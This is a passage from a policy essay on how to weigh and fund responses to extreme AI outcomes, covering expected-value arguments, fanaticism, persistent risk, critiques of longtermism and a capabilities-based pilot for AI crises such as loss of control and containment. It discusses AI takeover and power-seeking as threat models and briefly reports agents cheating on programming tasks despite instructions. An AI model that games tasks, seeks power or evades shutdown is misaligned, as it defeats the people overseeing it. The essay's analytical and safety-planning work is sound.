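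Cost-benefit analysis can include some of what these models omit. Shulman and Thornley point out that people will pay to uphold moral commitments, and that US agencies have counted this willingness to pay. When the Justice Department assessed rules for prisons, for example, it estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape. Researchers could similarly ask citizens what they would pay to reduce the chance of permanent dictatorship. If the average answer for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction were $100, the total for 340 million people would be $34 billion. Most people have never thought about such a choice, so their answers would be rough, and the method would give no weight to digital minds unless enough humans cared about them.

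## Ethical arguments for putting the most extreme outcomes first, and objections

Cost-benefit analysis usually counts what people alive today would pay to avoid a catastrophe. But a catastrophe could also determine whether later generations exist and how well they live, and many philosophers think most of the loss lies there. Their argument for putting the most extreme outcomes first runs roughly as follows:

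1. Some outcomes that transformative AI could cause are vastly worse than others.
2. Policy can change how likely those outcomes are.
3. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.
4. If the difference in value is vast enough, even a small change in probability is worth more than anything else the same resources could achieve.
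5. So policy resources should go to the most extreme outcomes first.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on hospitals that will certainly save 10,000 lives, or on a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the programme saves 800 lives on average, so the hospitals are the better choice. But if extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the programme saves a billion lives on average. The better choice depends on whether future people count, how many there would be, and whether anyone can detect a change in risk as small as one in ten million.

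### Survival, suffering and better futures

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. If the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live, as Bostrom assumes, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Including digital minds spread through space could raise the total to 10⁵² lives.

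The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, thought that the step from a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity to one that kills everyone is worse than the step from peace to the war that kills 99%. Most people think the opposite, but Parfit's reason was that only a war that killed everyone would end human history.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Besides going extinct, humanity could suffer such a catastrophe by stagnating permanently, or by reaching its full technological power in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" form. A worldwide tyranny that eventually fell would not count as an existential catastrophe.

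People who focus on suffering can accept this arithmetic but disagree about which outcome is worst. S-risks are risks of suffering far beyond anything in history. Such suffering could occur even if humanity survives, so improving the chance of survival does not necessarily reduce these risks.

A thought experiment in MacAskill and Assadi (2026), *Beyond existential risk*, supports giving suffering extra weight. Few of us would risk the extinction of a society of a hundred billion free and very happy people for a small chance of something even better, which suggests that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. But if a solar system were full of beings in agony, making it ten times larger would seem about ten times worse, so badness apparently has no such limit.

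If both intuitions are right, the badness of the worst futures could so far exceed the goodness of the best that human survival would be bad on balance, even if the worst were extremely unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi use this result as a reason to doubt that goodness has a low ceiling. Worrying about s-risks does not require accepting the result, however. If extinction had a 10% chance, vast suffering had a 0.9% chance, and both were equally easy to prevent, the suffering would deserve priority as long as it was more than about 11 times as bad as extinction.

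The research group Forethought argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) models the expected value of the future as roughly S × F, where S is the probability of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe and F is the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible value. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

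These numbers depend on the assumption that a pleasant future would still fall far short of the best one. Someone who thought a free, rich and peaceful society was already close to the best might set F at 90%. Guaranteeing survival would then add 18%, and perfecting the future only 8%.

MacAskill and Trammell also consider that the worlds most likely to need saving may have less valuable futures. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world or a badly run one. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, a future worth 19% of the best possible. The badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If our efforts prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. The future we saved is then worth 1.9% of the best on average, compared with the 10% we would have expected beforehand.

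Maximising the chance of survival can even do harm. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, terrorists could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and a strong world government would cut the risk from 1% to zero. But it would also make all later civilisation 5% less valuable by locking in more authoritarian control. The future's expected value would be 95% of what it could have been with the government, and 99% without it. Anyone following maxipok would still choose the government.

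Bostrom's rule works best if nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because groups with different values may divide the world's resources, or eventually those of space, and produce a future in between. Their conclusion seems right for permanent political arrangements, which can be better or worse by degrees. Applying it still requires some way to predict which arrangements will last.

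None of these authors ranks all the neglected scenarios, but their arguments imply quite different priorities.

| Scenario | Preventing existential catastrophe | Preventing extreme suffering | Improving futures in which humanity survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | At or near the top | High if the AI might create suffering minds, lower if it would simply kill everyone | Important, but one priority among several |
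| AI-enabled coup | High if the regime would be permanent and very bad | High if the ruler might be cruel | Near the top, since even a short-lived regime could shape permanent institutions |
| Gradual disempowerment | High if people permanently lost most of their potential | High only if the resulting economy might create vast suffering | High, because it affects whose values guide the future |
| Conflict between AI systems | High if it could kill everyone | Near the top, because threats could involve suffering on purpose | Matters mostly through who holds power afterwards |
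| Mistreated digital minds | High only if the mistreatment would be vast and permanent | At or near the top | Near the top, because early laws might last |

### Why the next dollar can matter more where little is spent

Even the worst outcome would be a poor target if nobody could do anything about it. Funders therefore often compare problems by importance (how much good solving the problem would do), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how few resources already go to it).

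The usual case for neglected problems assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of spending solves the same additional share of a problem. Let x be current spending, V the value of solving the whole problem, and k a measure of tractability. The value achieved so far is V × k × ln(x), plus a constant. The next dollar is worth the derivative of this:

V × k / x.

Here V is importance, k is tractability and 1/x is neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because raising spending from $1 million to $2 million brings as much progress as raising it from $100 million to $200 million, but costs a hundredth as much.

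Suppose $100 million a year goes to preventing AI takeover and $1 million to preventing conflict between AI systems. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the next dollar does 100 times as much good when spent on preventing conflict. But if conflict is 20 times less important and 10 times less tractable, that ratio falls to 100 / (20 × 10) = 0.5, so the next dollar does twice as much good when spent on preventing takeover.

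The advantage also shrinks as spending on conflict grows. A $9 million grant would increase spending on conflict tenfold, or spending on takeover by 9%. If the two problems were equally important and tractable, the grant would achieve about 27 times as much on conflict as on takeover, rather than 100 times as much.

Logarithmic returns are an assumption that cannot hold down to zero spending, where the formula gives the first dollar infinite value. In reality, spending may achieve nothing until it is enough to employ someone who knows the subject. Some problems also have thresholds. For example, a treaty to limit military AI might do little until the last major power signs it.

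MacAskill and Trammell use the same framework to compare flourishing with survival. They guess that flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Work on flourishing would then be about 100 times more valuable, if the guesses are taken literally and neglect and tractability cancel out. They claim only that the two are at least roughly similar in value, which is wise given how imprecise the guesses are.

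### Fields that are empty for a reason

A problem may be neglected because efforts to solve it don't work. If experienced funders have examined it and decided not to fund it, its low budget is some evidence that more money would do little good.

The reason a problem is neglected therefore matters a great deal. Nobody earns money by protecting digital minds or people born in 2300, and neither group can vote, so those problems could be neglected even if good solutions exist. Limits on what presidents can order AI systems to do might be neglected because presidents oppose them, in which case the work will be harder than one would expect from the small budget.

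Forethought concedes much of this. Campaigners against extinction can appeal to most people's desire to survive, while few people care how anyone will use distant star systems. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for space or AI rights usually require other countries to agree. Some of the work may also arrive too late, since AI safety took many years to develop as a field.

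The best reply is that uncertainty about tractability reduces the value of funding a neglected field less than one might think. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nothing can be done about a neglected problem and a 10% chance that it is as tractable as a better-known one. If the neglected problem gets a hundredth of the funding, the next dollar spent on it is still worth ten times as much on average. Early funding can also show whether the problem is tractable.

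MacAskill and Trammell add that extremely intractable problems are probably rare. If doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need about 1,000 times the resources for the same progress. They also point out that AI takeover and engineered pandemics looked hopeless a decade earlier, when donors had almost nowhere to send money, and that dozens of organisations now work on each.

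This history is encouraging, but hopeless-looking fields that grew are easier to remember than those that failed. The growth also shows that money can create organisations, but not that those organisations reduce risk.

### Small probabilities and selected errors

People who look for the most extreme outcomes will tend to find mistakes. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 far-fetched dangers, each with a true probability of one in a million. They estimate 990 of the probabilities correctly but overestimate the other ten a thousandfold. If the dangers are equally severe, those ten errors will top the list, and a government that funds the top ten will be funding only mistakes. Adding more speculative scenarios makes the problem worse, especially if the people who propose them can also choose how many future lives are at stake.

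Bostrom points out that errors can also lead analysts to underestimate a risk. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening when the analysis is flawed, the possibility of a flaw raises the overall probability to about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original estimate.

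This is a good reason not to dismiss a danger just because one calculation makes it look negligible. But it does not solve the selection problem, because ranking dangers by their estimated severity still tends to put overestimates near the top. The remedy is to discount estimates more heavily when they are more surprising or have weaker evidence, which will usually lower speculative estimates more than well-supported ones.

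The objection also applies more strongly to some scenarios than to others. Experts in the 2026 Delphi study gave several AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Those estimates may be too high, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the risks to count as tiny. An s-risk depends on a longer chain of events, so an error at any step matters more. For every scenario, estimating how much a particular programme would change the probability is much harder than estimating the probability itself.

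### Fanaticism

Choosing by expected value can be hard to accept even when the small probabilities are perfectly reliable. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who could give it to a malaria charity and certainly save one life. The donor could instead fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future, with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance that the donation leads to infinitely many blissful lives. Funding the research has the higher expected value, but it would almost certainly achieve nothing, and the person the malaria charity would have saved would die.

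The example also works with finite payoffs. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any chance of winning, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how good an outcome can be must accept this view.

Most people find it absurd that a tiny chance of an enormous good could be better than a near-certain modest one, but this view is hard to reject. In Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ more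 years, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of these unattractive features:

- It is reckless, meaning that it favours giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough gain.
- It is timid, meaning that at some point it allows people to refuse a slight extra risk however much better the prize becomes.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

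Timidity has strange consequences, though it may sound like common sense. The most natural timid view puts a ceiling on total value. The importance of saving a life today then depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling, and so on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt.

Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a threshold, such as one in a million. This is practical, but whether a danger falls below the threshold depends on how specifically one describes it. An official could divide a 1% risk into 100,000 specific versions, each with a one-in-ten-million chance, and then ignore them all.

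The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people can ignore tiny probabilities because they live only once and make too few decisions to expect a long shot to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so long shots can succeed across the world as a whole. If 1,000 independent programmes each had a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. This is a good argument for funding many long shots with odds like these, but it does little to justify acting on a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, because nobody could repeat such a gamble often enough to have a realistic hope of success.

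Wilkinson also distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. That is clearly a mistake, but people who misjudge a 1% chance can still be right about a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

In AI policy, fanaticism is therefore a problem mainly for arguments that need astronomical stakes to outweigh a negligible probability. If the chance of an AI takeover or coup is anywhere near what experts estimate, a government can make preventing one a high priority without being fanatical, just as it prepares for pandemics. As the previous section explained, modest spending on AI safety could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if the test gives no weight to future generations.

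### How persistent risk shrinks the future

The huge numbers also depend on the assumption that humanity will last a long time if it survives the current danger. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people who consider the world very dangerous should not expect this.

In the simplest model, every century of human life has value v and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

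v(1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999v. Now suppose a policy reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. It adds f × r to the chance of survival, and surviving this century is worth v / r, so the benefit is

f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes a policy more likely to save the world, but it also means the saved world will not last as long, and these two effects cancel out.

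Later centuries may be more valuable than this one because more people may live in them, with better lives. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth under different assumptions about the value of later centuries, expressed as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Risk of extinction per century | Value stays constant | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the square of time |
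| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth helps much less when the risk is high. If the risk started at 20% per century and every century had the same value, even a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of one century's value.

Persistent risk also weakens the case for improving the future and for preventing vast suffering. If something is likely to destroy civilisation within a few centuries, it is also likely to end a bad constitution or the suffering of a vast number of minds.

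The best reply to this objection is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the current period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. The argument also depends on how soon the danger passes. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the benefit falls to about 2.8 centuries.

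Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Growiec and Prettner give it some support, since they judge the risk of extinction from other causes to be several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from misaligned AI. If they are right, and people only have to make AI safe once, the future could be very long. But people may have to keep AI safe as it changes, and AI may help create new weapons.

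*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that it would be overconfident to treat very long survival as almost impossible. Uncertainty about the annual risk of extinction raises humanity's expected survival time. If annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, expected survival is about 5,500 years, the average of about 1,000 years under the higher risk and 10,000 under the lower. A constant annual risk of about 0.018% would give the same result, and that is much closer to the lower estimate than to the higher one.

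Thorstad's model is therefore a strong objection to claims of astronomical value, but not to all work on extreme risks, because a tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous benefit. The model matters most for policies with minute effects. On the model's simplest assumptions, a policy that lowered the risk by a trillionth of its level might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

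A later paper, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), challenges the probability of an AI takeover. Many arguments that AI systems will take over start from the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems will seek it. Thorstad replies that money is useful to almost everyone too, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that a dangerous AI system would need to value power so highly, or people so little, that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity, and that small errors in its goals would not be enough. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

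That answer is weak evidence about behaviour, because a system can know a rule and still break it. In Vaid's experiments, many agents cheated despite instructions not to. But cheating on a programming exercise is far from disempowering humanity, so Thorstad is right that proponents need an argument about the degree of misalignment. If takeover were less likely, coups and gradual disempowerment would be relatively more important, since neither requires AI systems to want power.

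### Present harms and the interests of industry

Some critics object more to the political effects of the arithmetic than to the arithmetic itself. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, published the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The paper accepts that long-term risks are serious, but argues that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, draws attention and money away from people AI already harms.

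Loi and colleagues argue that longtermists treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable and ask only how to align it, when citizens could also ask whether anyone should build it. They consider the probabilities longtermists use falsely precise, because expert surveys record personal judgements, not observed frequencies. They also think the calculations look neutral but favour one kind of ethics before anyone has debated it, because trillions of future lives are easy to multiply and dignity and justice are not.

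They also say this suits the industry. A company can fund research on superintelligence and appear responsible without changing its current products, while extra rules on discrimination or working conditions would cost it money now. As evidence of influence, they cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and a fellowship it funded that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy.

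The charge of inevitability applies better to some company executives than to the ethical argument, which works only if policy can change what happens. People can work to prevent dangerous AI without thinking it is certain, and those who want to slow or stop AI development do not consider that development inevitable. Subjective probabilities are also hard to avoid. A government that refuses to estimate the chance of a catastrophe still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and will rely on an unstated guess.

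The evidence that long-term dangers crowd out present ones is weak. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. In US federal documents up to January 2026, AI that pursues its own goals appeared far less often than everyday problems such as unreliable systems. A large grant total shows that a funder cares about AI safety, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to workers or victims of discrimination. The web version of the position paper cites a 2023 forum post on AI safety funding for the $336 million figure, and that post cannot show where the money would otherwise have gone. Crowding out is more plausible in small settings, such as a single Senate office, where a few staff decide what gets attention.

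Whether a focus on extreme outcomes benefits companies depends on the remedy. Voluntary research on superintelligence costs them little, but independent audits, limits on what executives can do with their own models, and delays to new releases can cost a great deal. A company's stake in an argument does not make the argument false, but it is a good reason not to let companies decide which risks count as serious.

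The criticism about rights is harder to answer. If no benefit can justify a government violating people's rights, no number of future lives can. Forethought accepts that other moral considerations matter, including special obligations to people alive today, and does not claim that everyone must always maximise the good. This concession limits step 4 of the argument, because the value of the far future no longer automatically overrides everything else. It still allows heavy spending on extreme risks, as long as that spending respects those other considerations.

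Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists underrate dangers with complicated causes. For example, rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat. They acknowledge that this needs empirical research, but it fits Tversky and Kahneman's warning that people overestimate the probability of a single vivid scenario and underestimate the probability of failures with many possible causes. Their suspicion also weakens the claim that policymakers must choose between preventing present harms and preventing future ones. Courts that can stop a welfare agency from using an unfair algorithm today might later stop a president from using AI to escape the law.

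## Rules for dividing policy resources across scenarios

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact to decide what to prepare for, as the British government does for its risk register. Another approach is to list what a government might have to do in an emergency, such as tracing a stolen AI model or shutting down a data centre, and first fund the abilities that would help in many different emergencies.

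Ranking scenarios works well for floods, which have a long historical record, but badly under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Transformative AI is such a case because forecasters and AI experts give very different odds of catastrophe.

### Planning for many possible wars

The alternative, capabilities-based planning, comes from defence. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) defined it as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. American planners had previously designed forces around one particular war with one enemy.

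Davis starts with 15 possible conflicts, from a North Korean invasion of the South to raids on drug lords, and reduces them to seven difficult tasks. One task is to halt an invading army quickly. An army that meets little resistance can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so stopping it within 100 kilometres requires command systems that work almost from the first day. Davis does not try to list every useful ability, because leaders should concentrate on the important tasks that nobody else will take care of. The Air Force, for example, would seek control of the air without prompting.

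This kind of planning still needs scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) attributed the older method's failings more to its use of single scenarios than to its attention to threats.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a related method called robust decision making. Analysts use computers to test a plan against a huge number of possible futures, look for what the futures where it fails have in common, and then change the plan.

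*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper et al., 2013) describes how a water agency in southern California used robust decision making. The agency's 25-year plan failed, meaning it cost at least 20% more than expected, in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. Costs were high when three conditions combined: much less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water. The analysts then tested a plan that kept the same early steps but had the agency check its supplies every five years and act if a shortage was growing. This plan failed in about 30 futures. Adding more water recycling and storage reduced that number to 25.

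Most of the improvement therefore came from a commitment to check and adjust, which is encouraging for anyone with a small budget. But the agency had a good computer model of its water supply, and nobody has a comparable model of how AI will affect society. Adjusting later also works only if early mistakes are survivable, so a review every five years would be little use against a coup that succeeded in the second year.

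### A pilot for AI crises

Isaak Mengesha and colleagues adapted these methods to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). They chose four kinds of crisis and varied three yes-or-no features within each.

| Kind of crisis | Features that vary |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, whether AI has begun to improve itself |
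| Power concentration | Whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor has authority to use the AI this way, whether the AI acts without human approval |
| Biological attack | Intent, authority, concentration of access |
| Cyberattack | Intent, concentration of access, human approval |

Three features with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios per crisis, or 32 in all. The finished library has 28 scenarios by one of the paper's counts and 29 by another. Because the team tried to fill every combination, it could not drop a scenario merely for being odd. For example, one of the power combinations is a case where nobody meant to seize power, the actor had proper authority, and the AI acted alone. Experts voting for their favourite scenarios might never have picked it. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the more severe.

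A capability is an action plus its target, such as "contain" plus "computing power". For each capability in each scenario, raters answer five questions:

- Is it applicable, meaning that the crisis creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time?
- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it and nothing could replace it?
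- How effective is it, from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis)?
- How bad are its side effects, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years, or that falls on people the crisis barely threatened)?

A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its goals. Each rule sets conditions, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which the capability meets them.

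| Rule | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 |
| Worst-case insurance | The same as load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios |

None of the rules uses a probability, so officials who disagree about the odds of a takeover could still agree on what to buy.

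In the pilot, two forms of coordination, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under every rule except decisive-only. The ability to contain AI systems already in use met that rule in 32% of scenarios, more than any other capability, while mobilising institutions met it in only 4%. Coordination therefore seems to help a little in most crises but is rarely decisive.

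The team suggests that if this agreement between rules holds up, governments could act before settling how much risk to accept. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five rules allow capabilities that are only partly effective, which favours those that help a little in almost every scenario. The fifth rule, which has a stricter test, produced a different result.

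Containment was also what distinguished the worst cases. Nine of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were already useful in global catastrophes. The existential scenarios added four more, all of them forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Insurance against the worst might therefore be a short and concrete list. But 32% of 28 scenarios is nine, and only seven scenarios were existential, so containing deployed systems must also have been decisive in a few others. (The team had not yet rated the severity of the cyberattacks.)

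All these results are provisional, because the team's own members rated just 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Only seven scenarios are existential, so changing one judgement could noticeably alter the worst-case results. The results are therefore too uncertain to base a budget on.

Still, some of the paper's advice takes so few resources that governments could reasonably follow it on weak evidence. They could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check now whether they have working contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators. According to Chatham House research that the paper cites, governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, but it would have been better to have them beforehand.

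Expensive capabilities raise a harder problem because some are useless alone. In certain loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 were needed at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, a government with all of them would have a 0.9¹², or 28%, chance of success, and a government with only 11 would have no chance. A government that bought capabilities one at a time from the top of a list could therefore spend a lot before it became any safer. This contradicts the assumption of steadily diminishing returns behind many arguments for prioritizing neglected problems.

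Of the British systems, the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests the government's response capabilities, seems best placed to use this method. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes the assessment, which in 2026 had a dedicated team to challenge its findings for the first time. But it might also filter out the extremes because, like the risk register, it relies on "reasonable worst case" scenarios. The government is reviewing its risk assessment method, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027.

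### Dangers with no starting point

The team preferred crises with a clear trigger or tangible harm, which left out gradual disempowerment and the mistreatment of digital minds. Both therefore score zero under every rule, including worst-case insurance, however severe they might be. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids arguments about probability, but the weight each kind of risk receives then depends on which scenarios the team chose.

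Adding these dangers to the library would not be enough. Raters step through each scenario until they reach a point where a well-meaning government would both know that it should act and agree to do so, and gradual disempowerment may never reach such a point.

One remedy, suggested by the water agency's plan, is to set triggers in advance. A government could promise a review if less than half of its tax revenue ever came from taxes on wages, or if officials who supervise AI approved most of the errors that inspectors planted to test them. A company could decide now what it would do if tests found specified signs of distress in a model. Somebody would have to choose these thresholds with little evidence, and a government that disliked the result could move them. But even an arbitrary threshold would set a point at which somebody had to discuss a slowly developing danger.

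### How three rules choose three different projects

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose a government can afford one of three projects: a crisis centre that connects ministries with AI companies, stockpiles of generators and protective equipment, or the legal and technical power to shut down AI data centres. Officials consider four scenarios, and only one of them, a rogue AI system, could end humanity.

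| Project | Engineered pandemic | Cyberattack on the power grid | Coup by a head of state | Rogue AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis centre | Some help | Some help | No help | Some help, but replaceable |
| Stockpiles | Major help | Major help | No help | No help |
| Shutdown power | No help | No help | Harmful | Major help, irreplaceable |

Under the no-regret rule, the government builds the crisis centre, which helps in three of the four scenarios. Under the decisive-only rule, it buys the stockpiles, which make a major difference in two. Under the worst-case insurance rule, it creates the shutdown power, the only project with no substitute in the existential scenario.

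Ranking the projects by expected harm needs more numbers. Count the grid attack as 1 unit of harm, the pandemic and the coup as 100 each, and the rogue AI as 10,000. Give the grid attack a 20% chance, the pandemic 5% and the coup 2%. If major help halves the harm, the stockpiles prevent

0.5 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.2 × 1) = 2.6 units on average.

Let p be the chance of the rogue AI, and suppose a shutdown power makes a coup a tenth worse. The shutdown power then prevents

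(0.5 × p × 10,000) − (0.1 × 0.02 × 100) = 5,000p − 0.2 units.

It beats the stockpiles if p is above about 0.06%. At 1% it is nearly 20 times as valuable as the stockpiles, and at 0.01% it is worth about a tenth as much. Experts' estimates of p span a range at least this wide. If "some help" removes a tenth of the harm, the crisis centre never ranks first, although it easily did under the no-regret rule.

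The decision rules avoid this argument about p but still require value judgements. Choosing no-regret over worst-case insurance means deciding that frequent modest help matters more than protection from the worst outcome. The rules also leave out price. If the crisis centre cost a hundredth as much as the other projects, the government should probably build it whatever else it did. Like the rules, the pilot's method produces an order of priority, and dividing money between projects takes a further judgement.

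### Restricting AI or spreading it

In the example, the power to shut down data centres protects people from a rogue AI system but could also help a president switch off everyone else's AI. Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* discusses this kind of conflict. People who fear terrorists or runaway AI are drawn to control, such as limiting the best models to trusted users, keeping research secret and restricting open models, while fear of concentrated power leads people to favour distribution, with wide access to AI and more openness about how governments and companies use it.

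Barak expects neither extreme to end well, and the balance he favors depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, he thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because even a small hospital could afford round-the-clock monitoring and prompt repairs. So he would put at least as much effort into spreading defensive tools as into blocking attackers. He is less sure who has the advantage in biology. Models that refuse dangerous questions can delay misuse, but open models keep improving, so governments should use the delay to detect outbreaks earlier, speed up vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

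To guard against concentrated power, he wants courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI, so they can keep up with an executive that already uses it.

A single measure, such as a pause in AI development, can reduce some risks and increase others. A pause could give safety researchers time to catch up, but it could also protect the leading companies from new competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that had already tested weapons. If the pause covered new models but not sales of existing ones, companies might compete harder for customers before it ended. Inspectors with enough access to enforce the pause could themselves become a source of concentrated power.

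Barak writes in a personal capacity, but he works at OpenAI, which earns money from wide access to its models, so his preference for continued public release suits his employer. Still, the conflict he describes is real, and Forethought also warned about exclusive access in its work on coups. Barak's claim that monitoring can make wide release safe is less convincing for open models, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor their use.

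He thinks several measures would help in most scenarios, including technical safety research, stronger defences against attacks, and laws against using AI to grab power. But safety research could also make a coup easier by making AI reliably obedient, so it is a safer investment when combined with limits on what any one leader can order the systems to do.

Mengesha and colleagues' method could easily miss such conflicts. Raters imagine a well-meaning government using each capability, but in some scenarios of concentrated power the government is the danger. If a scenario creates no need for a capability, raters leave the rest of that capability's ratings blank, so a shutdown power might lose no points for helping a coup leader. A simple correction would be to ask what the worst plausible leader could do with each capability.

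A project that guards against one scenario but worsens another might need to be redesigned rather than rejected. For instance, a shutdown order could take effect immediately but lapse after 48 hours unless a court renewed it. That would preserve most of the protection against a rogue system and make the shutdown power less useful for a lasting seizure of the state.

### How timelines change the mix

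Some preparations take months and others take a decade, so the best mix of them depends on when the danger arrives. Forecasters still disagree widely about the timing. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Two days later, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

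These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because "Minimal AGI" is much easier to reach than full automation. A planner therefore has to decide which milestone makes each danger possible, as well as which forecasts to trust.

Suppose a government starts three projects in December 2026. A crisis centre takes six months, a shutdown power two years, and a treaty on military AI ten. If the danger begins with Minimal AGI and Legg is right, the shutdown power has at most a 35% chance of being ready in time, and the treaty has a lower chance. If the danger begins with full automation and Erdil is right, even the treaty has more than a 50% chance of being ready in time.

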